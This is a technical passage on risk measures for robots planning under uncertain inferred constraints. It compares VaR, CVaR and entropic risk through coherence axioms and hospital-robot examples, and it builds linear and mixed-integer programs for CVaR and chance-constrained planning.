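The confidence-aware method of Subramanian and colleagues uses VaR. They define the feasibility of a trajectory as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. The agent does not know this fraction, so a neural network compares the trajectory with each expert demonstration and outputs a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The method then takes the highest value that the fraction equals or exceeds with a chosen confidence. If that value is 0.6 at 90% confidence, the agent is 90% sure that at least 60% of people would call the trajectory safe. If the cost is one minus the fraction, its 90% quantile, or VaR, is 0.4.

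In tests with simulated robots at 70% confidence, the rate of constraint violations fell below 30% in four of five environments. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method tested did poorly. In one of the other environments, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% lowered both the violation rate and the reward. With the confidence fixed at 80%, more demonstrations led to higher rewards, because the method could infer a looser constraint with the same confidence.

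The match between 70% confidence and a violation rate under 30% is encouraging, but the definitions do not guarantee it. The confidence refers to whether the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, while the violation rate measures how often the policy breaks constraints when it runs. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the policy will respect the true constraints.

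The method also takes the quantile separately for each trajectory, before averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces. Suppose a policy chooses between two paths with equal probability. Each path has a cost of 1 under a different hypothesis, and each hypothesis has a probability of 4%. At 95% confidence, each path has a quantile of 0, so the policy seems to have no cost. But there is an 8% probability that one of the two hypotheses is true, in which case the policy's hypothesis cost is 0.5. The policy's 95% VaR and CVaR are therefore both 0.5.

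## Coherence and what it means for constraint costs

Each path in that last example has a VaR of 0, but a coin toss between them has a VaR of 0.5. This increase is a result of how VaR measures risk, and it also happens with bank portfolios. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, repeat the common criticism that the VaR of a portfolio can be larger than the sum of the VaRs of its parts, so a bank that manages its risk by VaR may have no reason to diversify.

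*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all four. The idea affected bank regulation in 2014, when the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) cites this change as a precedent and argues that robots need similar axioms.

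### The four axioms

Let C and C′ be the hypothesis costs of two policies, which vary with the hypothesis θ, and let R be a rule that turns such a cost into a single number. The first axiom is monotonicity:

if C ≤ C′ under every hypothesis, then R(C) ≤ R(C′).

If one policy costs no more than another under every hypothesis, a planner must not rate it as riskier. One popular measure, the mean plus the variance, violates this requirement. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely cases, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same cases. The first never costs more, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second. This happens because raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces the variance by more than it increases the mean.

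Translation equivariance says that a certain cost adds exactly its own amount to the risk:

R(C + a) = R(C) + a for any constant a.

If the robot incurs a cost of 0.3 under every hypothesis, the budget left for its other costs falls by 0.3. The axiom also means that limiting the risk of the cost to d is the same as limiting the risk of the cost minus d to 0. Route B has a CVaR of 1.8, so raising the budget from 1 to 1.8 would be just enough to admit it.

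Positive homogeneity concerns scale:

R(kC) = kR(C) for any k ≥ 0.

Positive homogeneity means that multiplying all the costs and the budget by ten does not change which policies the planner allows. An inferred cost function usually has no natural unit, so without this axiom an arbitrary choice of scale could change the robot's behaviour.

The last axiom, subadditivity, is the one that VaR fails:

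R(C + C′) ≤ R(C) + R(C′).

When a robot has two jobs, such as delivering supplies in the morning and collecting laundry in the afternoon, their constraint costs add up. If the risk measure is subadditive, the planner can split a risk budget of 1 into 0.6 for one job and 0.4 for the other and plan each separately, and the risk of the whole day will be at most 1.

### Two safe policies and an unsafe mixture

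Suppose the hospital robot has two more policies, F and G. F costs 4 if hypothesis θ_F is true and nothing otherwise. G costs 4 if θ_G is true and nothing otherwise. Each hypothesis has a probability of 4%, and they cannot both be true. The budget is 1 and the level is 95%.

| | Cost under θ_F (4%) | Cost under θ_G (4%) | Cost otherwise (92%) | Probability of violation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
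| F | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3.2 |
| G | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4% | 0 | 3.2 |
| F or G, by coin toss | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8% | 2 | 2 |
| F and G, costs added | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8% | 4 | 4 |

Both F and G pass a 5% chance constraint, but the coin toss fails because it is over budget under 8% of the posterior. If the robot carries out both policies and their costs add up, the VaR of the total cost is 4, although the separate VaRs add up to 0. The CVaR of the total is also 4, which is less than the separate CVaRs' sum of 6.4, so subadditivity holds for CVaR here.

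Acerbi and Tasche generalize this example: VaR fails whenever the tail probability is larger than the probability of one bad event but smaller than that of two. They remark that the case is less academic than it looks, since two risky bonds that never default together fit it. A posterior over many possible rules can fit it too. If five exclusive hypotheses have a probability of 2% each and each gives a different policy a high constraint cost, the robot may mix any two of the policies under a 5% chance constraint but not three.

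If all that matters is whether a rule is ever broken, the coin toss is worse than F, because it breaks a rule under twice as many hypotheses, with a probability of 8% instead of 4%. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and object to them only where costs vary in size. The robot's budget is on expected cumulative cost, which does vary in size. If θ_F is true, F breaks the rule on every run and the coin toss breaks it on half of them. For someone who cares about the number of broken rules, the coin toss replaces a 4% risk of a large overrun with an 8% risk of a smaller one, and CVaR rates it as safer, at 2 against 3.2.

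### Why CVaR is coherent

Rockafellar and Uryasev derive the coherence of CVaR from their minimisation formula. To prove subadditivity, let σ and σ′ be the thresholds that minimise the formula for C and C′. The amount by which C + C′ exceeds σ + σ′ is at most the excess of C over σ plus the excess of C′ over σ′, so using σ + σ′ as the threshold for the sum gives at most CVaR(C) + CVaR(C′). CVaR(C + C′) is the minimum over all thresholds, so it can't be larger. The other axioms follow because adding a constant to the cost moves the best threshold by the same constant, scaling the cost by a positive factor scales the threshold by the same factor, and raising a cost can only raise its excess over any threshold.

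Acerbi and Tasche prove the same result directly from the definition of the tail. The worst 5% of the posterior for the sum is generally not the worst 5% for C or for C′. The average of each cost over the sum's tail is therefore at most its average over its own tail.

Both proofs need the careful definition of CVaR. The simpler average over all costs at or above VaR is 0.16 for F and 0.16 for G but 4 for F + G, so it is not subadditive. Subadditivity is the usual reason for preferring CVaR to VaR.

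### Mixing policies

Subadditivity and positive homogeneity together make a risk measure convex. For any share k between 0 and 1,

R(kC + (1 − k)C′) ≤ R(kC) + R((1 − k)C′) = kR(C) + (1 − k)R(C′).

The left-hand side is the risk of a policy that follows the first plan with probability k and the second otherwise. That policy's cost under every hypothesis is the weighted average of the two plans' costs. Mixing therefore never raises CVaR above the weighted average of the two plans' CVaRs, so a mixture of two policies that meet a CVaR limit also meets it. A mixture of two policies that meet a chance constraint may violate it, as F and G show. This difference also makes CVaR much easier to optimise.

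How much a mixture helps depends on whether the same hypotheses make both policies costly. F and G are costly under different hypotheses, so tossing a coin between them lowers the CVaR from 3.2 to 2. Routes A and B both cost most under θ₃ and next most under θ₂, so tossing a coin between them gives costs of 0, 1.25 and 21 and a CVaR of 13.1, exactly halfway between the two routes' CVaRs of 24.4 and 1.8.

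Majumdar and Pavone make this second case a separate axiom, comonotone additivity, under which the risk of a sum of two costs is the sum of their risks if the costs always rise and fall together. Their other added axiom, law invariance, requires two costs with the same distribution to have the same risk. For inferred constraints, this means the risk of breaking a rule depends only on how probable the rule is and how much breaking it would cost. If one rule is more serious than another, the costs have to reflect that.

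### A worst case with a limit on it

CVaR has a second description, known as its dual representation. Instead of averaging over a tail, the planner changes the posterior probabilities in the way that makes the policy look worst, within limits, and takes the ordinary expected cost:

CVaR_α(C) = max over q of Σ_θ q(θ) C(π,θ),

where the new probabilities q(θ) sum to 1 and none is larger than p(θ) / (1 − α).

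At the 95% level, each hypothesis can be given up to 20 times its posterior probability. The worst case for route A puts as much weight as possible on θ₃, the highest-cost hypothesis, which gets 20 × 3% = 60%. The remaining 40% goes to θ₂, whose limit is 140%, leaving nothing for θ₁. The posterior (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) therefore becomes (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the expected cost is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 40 = 24.4, the same as before. Moving weight from a lower-cost hypothesis to a higher-cost one always raises the expected cost, so the worst case fills the highest-cost hypothesis to its limit, then the next. This is the same as ranking the hypotheses by cost and taking the top 5% of the posterior probability.

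The adversary in Rigter and colleagues' criterion works the same way, except that it can also change the probabilities of events within a hypothesis.

As Majumdar and Pavone explain, every coherent measure can be written this way, as the worst expected cost over a fixed convex set of probability distributions, and measures differ only in the set. Choosing a coherent measure therefore amounts to deciding how wrong the posterior might be. The set for CVaR includes distributions that give a hypothesis up to 20 times its posterior probability. A rule with a posterior probability of 0.1% can rise to 2% at most, and a rule that was never among the hypotheses stays at zero.

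The level sets how much room the adversary has:

| Level α | Largest factor | Reweighted posterior (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃) | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 1.27 | 0.165 |
| 50% | 2 | (0.80, 0.14, 0.06) | 2.54 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 10 | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 12.7 | 1.65 |
| 95% | 20 | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 24.4 | 1.8 |
| 97% and above | 33.3 or more | (0, 0, 1) | 40 | 2 |

At a level of 0 the probabilities cannot change, so CVaR is the posterior mean. As the level approaches 1, CVaR becomes the cost under the worst hypothesis, however improbable. With a finite set of hypotheses, it reaches this limit before the level gets to 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR equals the largest possible loss once the probability of that loss exceeds 1 − α. Someone who raises the level from 95% to 99% for the hospital robot has therefore switched to worst-case planning, perhaps unintentionally.

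Both limits are coherent, so coherence is a weak requirement. It permits both planning with the posterior mean and planning for the worst rule under consideration. Majumdar and Pavone's two extra axioms still leave many measures to choose from, since the measures that satisfy all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) applies one such average to a posterior over reward functions, combining the mean with CVaR at a single level using a weight that the user sets. The axioms do not determine this weight. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning it from how people judge risk in the application at hand.

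### Should twice the harm count exactly twice?

One objection to positive homogeneity is that doubling a dose of a sedative may do far more than twice the harm, so the risk should more than double.

One answer is that the cost should already measure the harm. If a double dose is ten times as harmful, its cost should be ten times as high. Homogeneity then applies only when all the costs double under every hypothesis. Majumdar and Pavone defend homogeneity in this sense, assuming that costs are in money. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that asks a robot's owner for a deposit to cover any damage it may cause. Doubling every cost is like counting in a currency worth half as much, so the deposit should double too.

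This answer is less convincing for a constrained Markov decision process, which adds up costs step by step. Without discounting, entering a forbidden area twice costs twice as much as entering it once. The cost function cannot make the second visit worse unless the state includes a record of the first, which most inference methods do not provide. A designer who thinks large totals are disproportionately bad may want the risk measure to reflect that.

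Convex risk measures allow this. They keep monotonicity, translation equivariance and convexity but drop the requirement that risk scale with cost. The best-known example is entropic risk,

R_η(C) = (1/η) log E[exp(ηC)],

where the expectation is over the posterior and η > 0 sets the degree of caution. It too runs from the posterior mean, as η approaches 0, to the worst hypothesis, as η grows. With η = 0.1, route A has an entropic risk of 9.6. If every cost doubles, its entropic risk rises to 45, more than four times as much, while its CVaR rises from 24.4 to 48.8.

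Entropic risk is closely related to CVaR. If an exponential curve replaces the ramp in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the minimum is the entropic risk. Both belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies this family to the rewards of single steps rather than to uncertainty about a constraint.

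The two measures also reweight the posterior differently. CVaR reweights it according to the order of the costs, so doubling every cost leaves the new probabilities unchanged. Entropic risk weights each hypothesis by exp(ηC) and penalizes moving away from the posterior. For route A, it gives θ₃ a weight of 63%, which rises to 99% when the costs are doubled.

The drawback is that η depends on the unit of cost. With η = 0.1, route B has an entropic risk of 0.18, well within the budget of 1. In units a hundred times smaller, its costs are 0, 150 and 200 and the budget is 100, but the entropic risk is 165, so the route exceeds the budget. Dividing η by 100 brings it back within budget. This adjustment is easy when someone has chosen the unit knowingly, as with money, but an inferred cost function may have a scale that nobody chose. Brown and colleagues note that their method extends to entropic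 risk, with convex programs in place of linear ones, so computation is not the main obstacle.

| Measure | Monotone | Translation-equivariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst hypothesis | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
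| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Majumdar and Pavone give a similar table, but they list the mean plus the variance as failing translation equivariance. That appears to be a mistake, since adding a constant raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

### When harms compound

Subadditivity seems wrong for harms that make each other worse. Suppose two robots each park in front of one of a ward's two fire exits, and a hypothesis with a probability of 5% forbids blocking the exits. The constraint cost is 1 if one exit is blocked and 40 if both are. Each robot's policy has a CVaR of 1 at the 95% level, and the two together have a CVaR of 40.

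Subadditivity still holds because it applies to the sum of the two costs, which is 2, and not to the cost of blocking both exits, which is 40. But the example shows that the planner can't split the budget between the robots and plan for each alone. It has to plan for both at once, with a cost function that depends on both positions. A measure that isn't subadditive would not solve the problem. Entropic risk would add risk for any two costs that fall under the same hypothesis, even if the robots are on different floors, and it would still start from a total of 2 instead of 40.

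Majumdar and Pavone themselves question subadditivity for some tasks. In their example, a humanoid robot's cost adds a penalty for leaning to a penalty for looking away from a target. The robot can't lean without also looking somewhere, so the risk of each penalty alone has no clear meaning, and they ask whether such tasks need different axioms. They think the axiom is reasonable for high-level decisions, where an agent can divide its effort between separate options. Choosing between routes is such a decision. The compounding objection also doesn't apply to mixing policies by a coin toss, as long as harm doesn't carry over from one run to the next, because each run follows only one of the policies. If harm builds up over several runs, as when the same patient is exposed every day, the average over runs is no longer the right cost, and this affects every measure in the table.

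### Judging a plan again halfway through

Coherence does not guarantee that a plan within budget at the start will stay within budget as it unfolds. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two wards with equal probability. Its plan costs 4 under θ_F in one ward and 4 under θ_G in the other, with no cost otherwise. Before the lift moves, the plan's expected cost is 2 under each hypothesis, so its CVaR is 2, within a budget of 2.5. Once the robot is in either ward, the rest of the plan has a CVaR of 3.2, which exceeds the budget.

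Majumdar and Pavone call this kind of reversal a failure of time consistency. They recommend applying a risk measure one step at a time, so that the risk at each step includes the risk of what follows and not just its cost. This would give 3.2 from the start. They admit that the result is harder to interpret than the risk of a total cost.

Inferred constraints also raise a more specific problem, because the figure of 3.2 requires θ_F to have a probability of 80% in one ward and θ_G to have 80% in the other. But the robot learns nothing about the rules from the lift, and the same hypothesis is true throughout the building. When the budget limits the average cost over many runs, the CVaR of 2 is the right figure, and the robot should keep to its plan without rechecking it against the full budget on arrival.

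## Linear programs for CVaR planning

The cost of a policy under any one hypothesis is linear in its occupancy measure, and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula lets us compute CVaR without ranking the hypotheses. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums. Linear programming solvers reliably find the best policy overall, whereas general optimisation methods may stop at a policy that is only better than similar ones.

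### Building the program

Suppose the posterior consists of N samples. Sample i has a cost function c_i and a weight p_i, and the weights sum to 1. Samples from a Markov chain all have a weight of 1/N. Let u(s,a) be the unknown entries of the occupancy measure, and let c_i·u stand for Σ₍s,a₎ c_i(s,a) u(s,a), the hypothesis cost under sample i. The CVaR limit is then

σ + Σ_i p_i (c_i·u − σ)₊ / (1 − α) ≤ d.

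The left-hand side is not linear, because (x)₊ has a kink at zero. The standard trick is to give each sample its own variable y_i, which must be at least as large as the excess and at least zero. The whole program is

maximise Σ₍s,a₎ r(s,a) u(s,a) subject to

Σ_a u(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ₍s,a₎ P(s′|s,a) u(s,a) for every state s′,

u(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action,

y_i ≥ c_i·u − σ and y_i ≥ 0 for every sample i,

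σ + Σ_i p_i y_i / (1 − α) ≤ d.

The objective is the expected reward. The Bellman flow equations for the states, with p₀ as the starting distribution, and the nonnegativity constraints are the conditions for a valid occupancy measure. The remaining lines impose the CVaR limit, with σ as a free variable that the solver chooses along with the policy.

The program allows exactly the policies whose CVaR is at most d, even though y_i can be larger than the excess. If the budget line holds with a larger y_i, it also holds with the exact excess, so any policy that satisfies the program for some σ has a CVaR of at most d. Conversely, if a policy's CVaR is at most d, setting σ to its VaR and each y_i to the excess satisfies every line.

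With 100 states, 4 actions and 2,000 samples, the program has 400 occupancy entries, 2,000 excesses and one threshold, for a total of 2,401 variables. Apart from the sign restrictions, it has 100 flow equations, 2,000 excess lines and one budget line. Current solvers handle a program of this size easily. The excess lines take up most of the memory, since each may involve all 400 occupancy entries, or 800,000 numbers in total. If every cost function is a weighted sum of ten features, such as closeness to patients, the planner can add one variable for each feature's expected discounted total and write the excess lines in terms of those ten variables.

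The planner can also shrink the program by merging repeated samples and adding their weights, since a Markov chain often stays at one hypothesis for many steps. If the 2,000 samples contain only 500 distinct hypotheses, the merged program has 901 variables and the same solution.

For very large posteriors, the planner can use the dual representation instead. A policy meets the CVaR limit exactly when c_q·u ≤ d for every allowed reweighting q of the posterior, where c_q = Σ_i q_i c_i. The planner first solves an ordinary constrained problem with the posterior mean as the only cost function. It then ranks the hypotheses by their cost under the resulting policy to find the worst reweighting, adds the constraint for that reweighting and solves again. It stops when the latest policy's CVaR is within budget. The problem solved in each round has only the 400 occupancy variables and a few budget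 constraints.

### The program for the three routes

The hospital robot makes a single choice, so the flow equations reduce to the requirement that the three probabilities sum to 1. With α = 0.95, 1 / (1 − α) is 20, and the program is

maximise 10u_A + 8u_B + 5u_C subject to

u_A + u_B + u_C = 1,

y₁ ≥ −σ,

y₂ ≥ u_A + 1.5u_B − σ,

y₃ ≥ 40u_A + 2u_B − σ,

σ + 20(0.90y₁ + 0.07y₂ + 0.03y₃) ≤ 1,

with every u and y at least zero. It has seven variables. To test route B alone, set u_B = 1. With σ = 1 the smallest allowed excesses are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the left-hand side of the budget line is 2.3. With σ = 1.5 the excesses are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the left-hand side is 1.8, the route's CVaR. No other σ gives less, so the program rejects route B as a fixed choice. It can still use route B some of the time.

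### Recovering the policy

The solver returns occupancies, and dividing each one by the total for its state gives the policy. In a state with no occupancy, the ratio is 0/0. If the model of the dynamics is right, the policy never reaches such a state, so the linear program does not determine an action there. A real robot may still reach one, so its designers should specify a safe default action.

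The policy may randomise, but usually in few states. Without a cost limit, a corner solution (the kind the simplex method returns) has at most as many non-zero entries as there are flow equations, so the policy takes one action in each state it reaches. One budget on expected cost allows one extra non-zero entry, so the policy may randomise in one state. A CVaR limit is equivalent to many budgets, one for each reweighting of the posterior. Several of these can bind at once when hypotheses tie at the threshold, and the policy may then randomise in several states.

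The value of σ in the solution need not be the VaR. If the best policy is well within the budget, many values of σ satisfy the constraints. For route C, whose cost is always zero, σ = 0.5 with every y_i at zero is feasible, although the VaR is 0. Anyone reporting the policy's VaR or CVaR should compute them afterwards from the hypothesis costs.

### Objective, penalty or limit

The expression σ + Σ_i p_i y_i / (1 − α) is linear, so it can also go into the objective. The simplest version ignores reward and minimises CVaR alone. This often produces an idle agent, since a robot that stays in its charging dock breaks no rules. But this version should be solved first, because it shows whether any policy meets the budget. If the smallest possible CVaR is 3 and the budget is 1, the constrained program has no solution, and somebody has to revise the budget, the hypotheses or the task. If the task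 has to be done, a designer can also minimise CVaR while requiring a minimum reward.

Another version subtracts CVaR from the reward with a weight κ and maximises

r·u − κ [σ + Σ_i p_i y_i / (1 − α)].

The program can also use a weighted average of the posterior mean and CVaR, λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR, with λ between 0 and 1. This average is linear in the program's variables, so it can serve as an objective or as a limit. With λ = 0.5, route B's average is (0.165 + 1.8) / 2 = 0.98, which is within a budget of 1, although its CVaR of 1.8 is not.

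| Form | Objective | Limit | What the designer sets, besides α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | maximise reward | CVaR ≤ d | budget d |
| CVaR alone | minimise CVaR | none | nothing |
| Reward floor | minimise CVaR | reward ≥ R | floor R |
| Penalty | maximise reward − κ × CVaR | none | weight κ |
| Mixed objective | minimise λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR | none | weight λ |
| Mixed limit | maximise reward | λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR ≤ d | λ and d |

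The penalty and the constraint are closely related. Suppose u* maximises the penalised objective for some κ, and its CVaR is d*. Any other policy u satisfies

r·u − κ CVaR(u) ≤ r·u* − κ d*.

If CVaR(u) is at most d*, then r·u is at most r·u*. Every penalised solution is therefore also the best policy for a budget equal to its own CVaR.

The opposite direction uses the Lagrangian, r·u − κ(CVaR(u) − d), which subtracts κ for each unit by which CVaR exceeds the budget. If the constrained program has a solution, linear programming theory guarantees a κ ≥ 0 for which that solution also maximises the Lagrangian. This κ is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. But other policies may maximise the Lagrangian equally well, which causes problems in practice.

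Suppose a cleaning robot has a fast policy with a reward of 10 and a CVaR of 4, and a slow policy with a reward of 4 and no cost under any hypothesis. The budget is 1. If the robot uses the fast policy with probability k, its reward is 4 + 6k and its CVaR is 4k, so the best choice is k = 0.25, with a reward of 5.5. The penalised objective, reward minus κ times CVaR, is 4 + (6 − 4κ)k. It is largest at k = 1 when κ is below 1.5, which gives a CVaR of 4, and at k = 0 when κ is above 1.5, which leaves the whole budget unused. At κ = 1.5 every k gives the same value, so no κ makes k = 0.25 the unique optimum.

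A CVaR penalty sometimes selects a randomised policy. Policies F and G each have a CVaR of 3.2, while a coin toss between them has a CVaR of 2. If F and G bring the same reward, any positive penalty weight κ favours the coin toss because mixing reduces the risk. With a finite set of hypotheses, the highest reachable reward is a piecewise linear function of the CVaR budget. The penalised form finds the policies at the corners of that graph, some of which may randomise, but misses those on the straight segments between corners, where most budgets fall.

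Algorithms that adjust κ as they learn, raising it when the policy is over budget and lowering it otherwise, tend to swing between the two corners in such cases. One remedy is to keep both policies and pick one at random at the start of each run. The cleaning robot would use the fast one in a quarter of its runs.

Like an inferred penalty, a weight may fail to carry over to a new task. If the fast policy's reward rises to 12, a robot with κ = 1.6 switches from always slow to always fast, while a robot under the constraint still uses the fast policy a quarter of the time. A weight makes more sense when harm trades off against reward at a known rate, as it might with money.

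### A program written for rewards

Brown and colleagues were the first to use this construction for imitation learning, in a method they call BROIL, after the initials of their paper's title. Their posterior is over reward functions, so CVaR covers the lower tail. With R_i for the i-th sampled reward function, BROIL maximises

λ Σ_i p_i R_i·u + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ_i p_i (σ − R_i·u)₊ / (1 − α)]

over u and σ, subject to the flow equations. Replacing each reward function by minus a cost function and reversing the sign of σ turns this into the mixed objective in the table above.

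BROIL has no separate task reward, but adding one is easy. Let each sampled reward be R_i = r − κc_i, where r is known and only the cost is uncertain. The known part r·u is the same under every hypothesis, so by translation equivariance it comes out of the CVaR, and the objective becomes

r·u − κ [λ × mean cost + (1 − λ) × CVaR of cost].

BROIL can therefore already plan with inferred constraints in the penalty form. Limiting the bracketed term instead of penalizing it means that the program may have no solution, whereas BROIL always returns a policy. The designer also chooses a budget in units of cost instead of an exchange rate between cost and reward.

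The scale of each sampled function also matters more. Brown and colleagues normalize every sampled weight vector to length 1, reasoning that multiplying a reward function by a constant does not change its best policy. Costs can't be rescaled freely under a fixed budget d, because doubling every cost has the same effect as halving d.

Anyone implementing the method should use the paper's main text, because the appendix has a sign error. The appendix rewrites the program in standard form for solvers, with a variable z_i for each excess, but puts a plus sign before the excess term where the main text has a minus. With the plus sign, larger excesses improve the objective, so the program has no finite optimum.

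The second version of BROIL measures a policy against the demonstrator. It replaces the return with the return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis, and calls the result baseline regret. For costs, the excess lines become

y_i ≥ c_i·u − c_i·u_E − σ,

where u_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the budget limits how much more than the demonstrator the agent may cost in the tail. Suppose a further hypothesis, with a probability of 3%, forbids the only door to the ward and puts a cost of 50 on using it. Every delivery then has a CVaR of at least 0.03 × 50 / 0.05 = 30, and no policy that delivers anything meets a budget of 1. If the staff use the door for every delivery too, that cost cancels and the robot can work. The price is that the robot may copy any violation the staff commit, because it only answers for costs beyond theirs.

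A planner rarely knows u_E exactly. For costs that are weighted sums of features, Brown and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's discounted feature totals by averaging over the demonstrations, then multiply them by each sample's weights. They also point out that the demonstrator's mean return is a constant that the solver can ignore. This holds only when the mixed measure is the objective, because in a limit on that measure the demonstrator's mean cost determines how much cost the agent may incur.

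Solving the linear program for a 60 by 60 grid (3,600 states) took 119.34 seconds on average on a laptop, using the standard solver in SciPy, a free scientific library. Further tests varied the number of states with the number of reward hypotheses fixed at 200, and the number of hypotheses with the number of states fixed at 100. Brown and colleagues conclude that instances with thousands of states and thousands of hypotheses can easily be solved.

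Those times exclude posterior inference, for which Brown and colleagues discard the first 500 steps of the Markov chain and thin the rest to reduce the correlation between samples. To yield 2,000 samples, a chain that kept one step in five would need about 10,500 steps, each with its own decision problem to solve, so inference can easily take longer than planning. The paper also compares its planning time with the two hours that a per-episode CVaR method needed on a grid of similar size. That method solves a different problem, with a known reward and random outcomes, so the comparison mostly shows how much easier epistemic CVaR is to optimise.

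### The price of a chance constraint

The chance-constrained version of the same problem needs yes-or-no decisions. Each sample gets a binary variable b_i, which is 1 if the policy may violate the budget under that sample and 0 if it may not:

c_i·u ≤ d + M b_i, with b_i equal to 0 or 1,

Σ_i p_i b_i ≤ ε.

M is a number at least as large as any possible overrun, so setting b_i to 1 removes the limit for sample i. For the hospital robot, M = 0.5 is large enough for θ₂ and M = 39 for θ₃. The last line becomes 0.07b₂ + 0.03b₃ ≤ 0.05, so the robot may ignore the limit for θ₃ but not for θ₂.

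A program that mixes binary and ordinary variables is a mixed-integer program. With 2,000 equally weighted samples and ε = 5%, the solver has to choose which 100 samples may violate the constraint, and the number of possible choices has more than 170 digits. Good solvers rule out most of them without trying them, using bounds found by letting the binary variables take fractional values. These bounds can be weak. When b_i can be fractional, its smallest allowed value is the overrun divided by M, so the program only limits the expected overrun to εM. If the robot's planner used M = 39 for every hypothesis, that limit would be 1.95, and all three routes would pass, including route B, which violates the original chance constraint.

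Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied the closely related problem of finding the highest return that a policy can guarantee with a given probability. They found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. Brown and colleagues cite them for the result that optimising VaR with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means that a method able to solve every instance quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Small or well-structured instances may still be solvable, and the robot's problem, with three hypotheses, is easy to solve.

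The best-known tractable case is a Gaussian posterior. If the cost vector has mean c̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the cost of a policy with occupancy u is Gaussian with mean c̄·u and standard deviation √(uᵀΣu). The chance constraint is then

c̄·u + z √(uᵀΣu) ≤ d,

where z is the (1 − ε)-quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for ε = 5%. The square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on u, and a limit of this kind makes the problem a second-order cone program. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023), which reviews Delage and Mannor's Gaussian model, notes that commercial solvers handle such programs efficiently. Replacing 1.645 with 2.063 gives the CVaR limit for the same posterior, so a Gaussian planner gains no speed by choosing the chance constraint.

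*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* criticizes the model for needing the exact distribution as input. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) instead requires the constraint to hold under every distribution in a set. The problem is still a second-order cone program if the set is defined by limits on the mean and covariance, or on certain statistical distances from a reference distribution. With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, the problem needs binary variables again.

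Those results assume that the uncertain quantities can take any value. Constraint costs are usually non-negative, and for non-negative quantities the same work leads to problems that are much harder to solve in general. The Gaussian model avoids this difficulty by allowing negative costs. A Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of route A's cost gives negative costs a probability of about 43%, although a negative cost would mean rewarding the robot for breaking a rule.

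Approximations give up some reward for speed. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) replaces the percentile problem with a worst case over a set of models. Worst-case planning is tractable if the set treats each state and action separately, a property called rectangularity. With inferred constraints, a rectangular set can combine rules that no single hypothesis contains. A coin toss between F and G has an expected cost of 2 under both θ_F and θ_G, but a rectangular set could apply both rules at once and give 4. Brown and colleagues' program does not need rectangularity, because each sample enters it as a whole cost function.

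Go and colleagues remove the binary variables by fixing them before optimising the decision. Their scenario subset consists of the samples with the largest weights. Any decision that satisfies the constraints in all of these samples meets the chance constraint on the sampled posterior. But because the selection does not depend on the costs or rewards, it may include a sample whose constraints a better plan would violate.

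For example, the hypotheses for policies F and G, θ_F and θ_G, each have a probability of 4%, so they tie, and the rule keeps one and drops the other. Suppose F has a reward of 10 and G a reward of 8. If the rule drops θ_F, the planner can always use F. If it drops θ_G, the planner can always use G but has to limit F, and loses reward for no reason. When samples from a Markov chain all have the same weight, every choice is a tie, so the subset is arbitrary.

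Go and colleagues use the rule in experimental design, for quarantine rates and drug doses. They report how long each evaluation of a design takes with CVaR and with the scenario subset, an approximation that avoids the hard part of a chance constraint. CVaR took about as long as the scenario subset with the epidemic model (395 seconds against 387) and about three times as long with the drug model (16.1 seconds against 5.4).

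### Where the program stops being linear

A system with a manageable number of states gives a linear program even if its dynamics are nonlinear, because the transition probabilities enter the flow equations as fixed numbers. But the number of states can be too large to manage. For example, a vehicle described by six quantities, with 20 values for each, has 64 million states. A planner can avoid listing the states by choosing a sequence of actions directly, but the positions then depend nonlinearly on those actions. This generally makes the cost a nonconvex function of the plan, so the solver may stop at a plan that is only locally optimal.

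Uncertainty about the dynamics causes a different problem. The program relies on one occupancy measure that serves every hypothesis. If the hypotheses disagree about the transitions, the same policy produces a different occupancy measure u_i under each, and the planner has to ensure that they all come from one policy:

u_i(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_b u_i(s,b).

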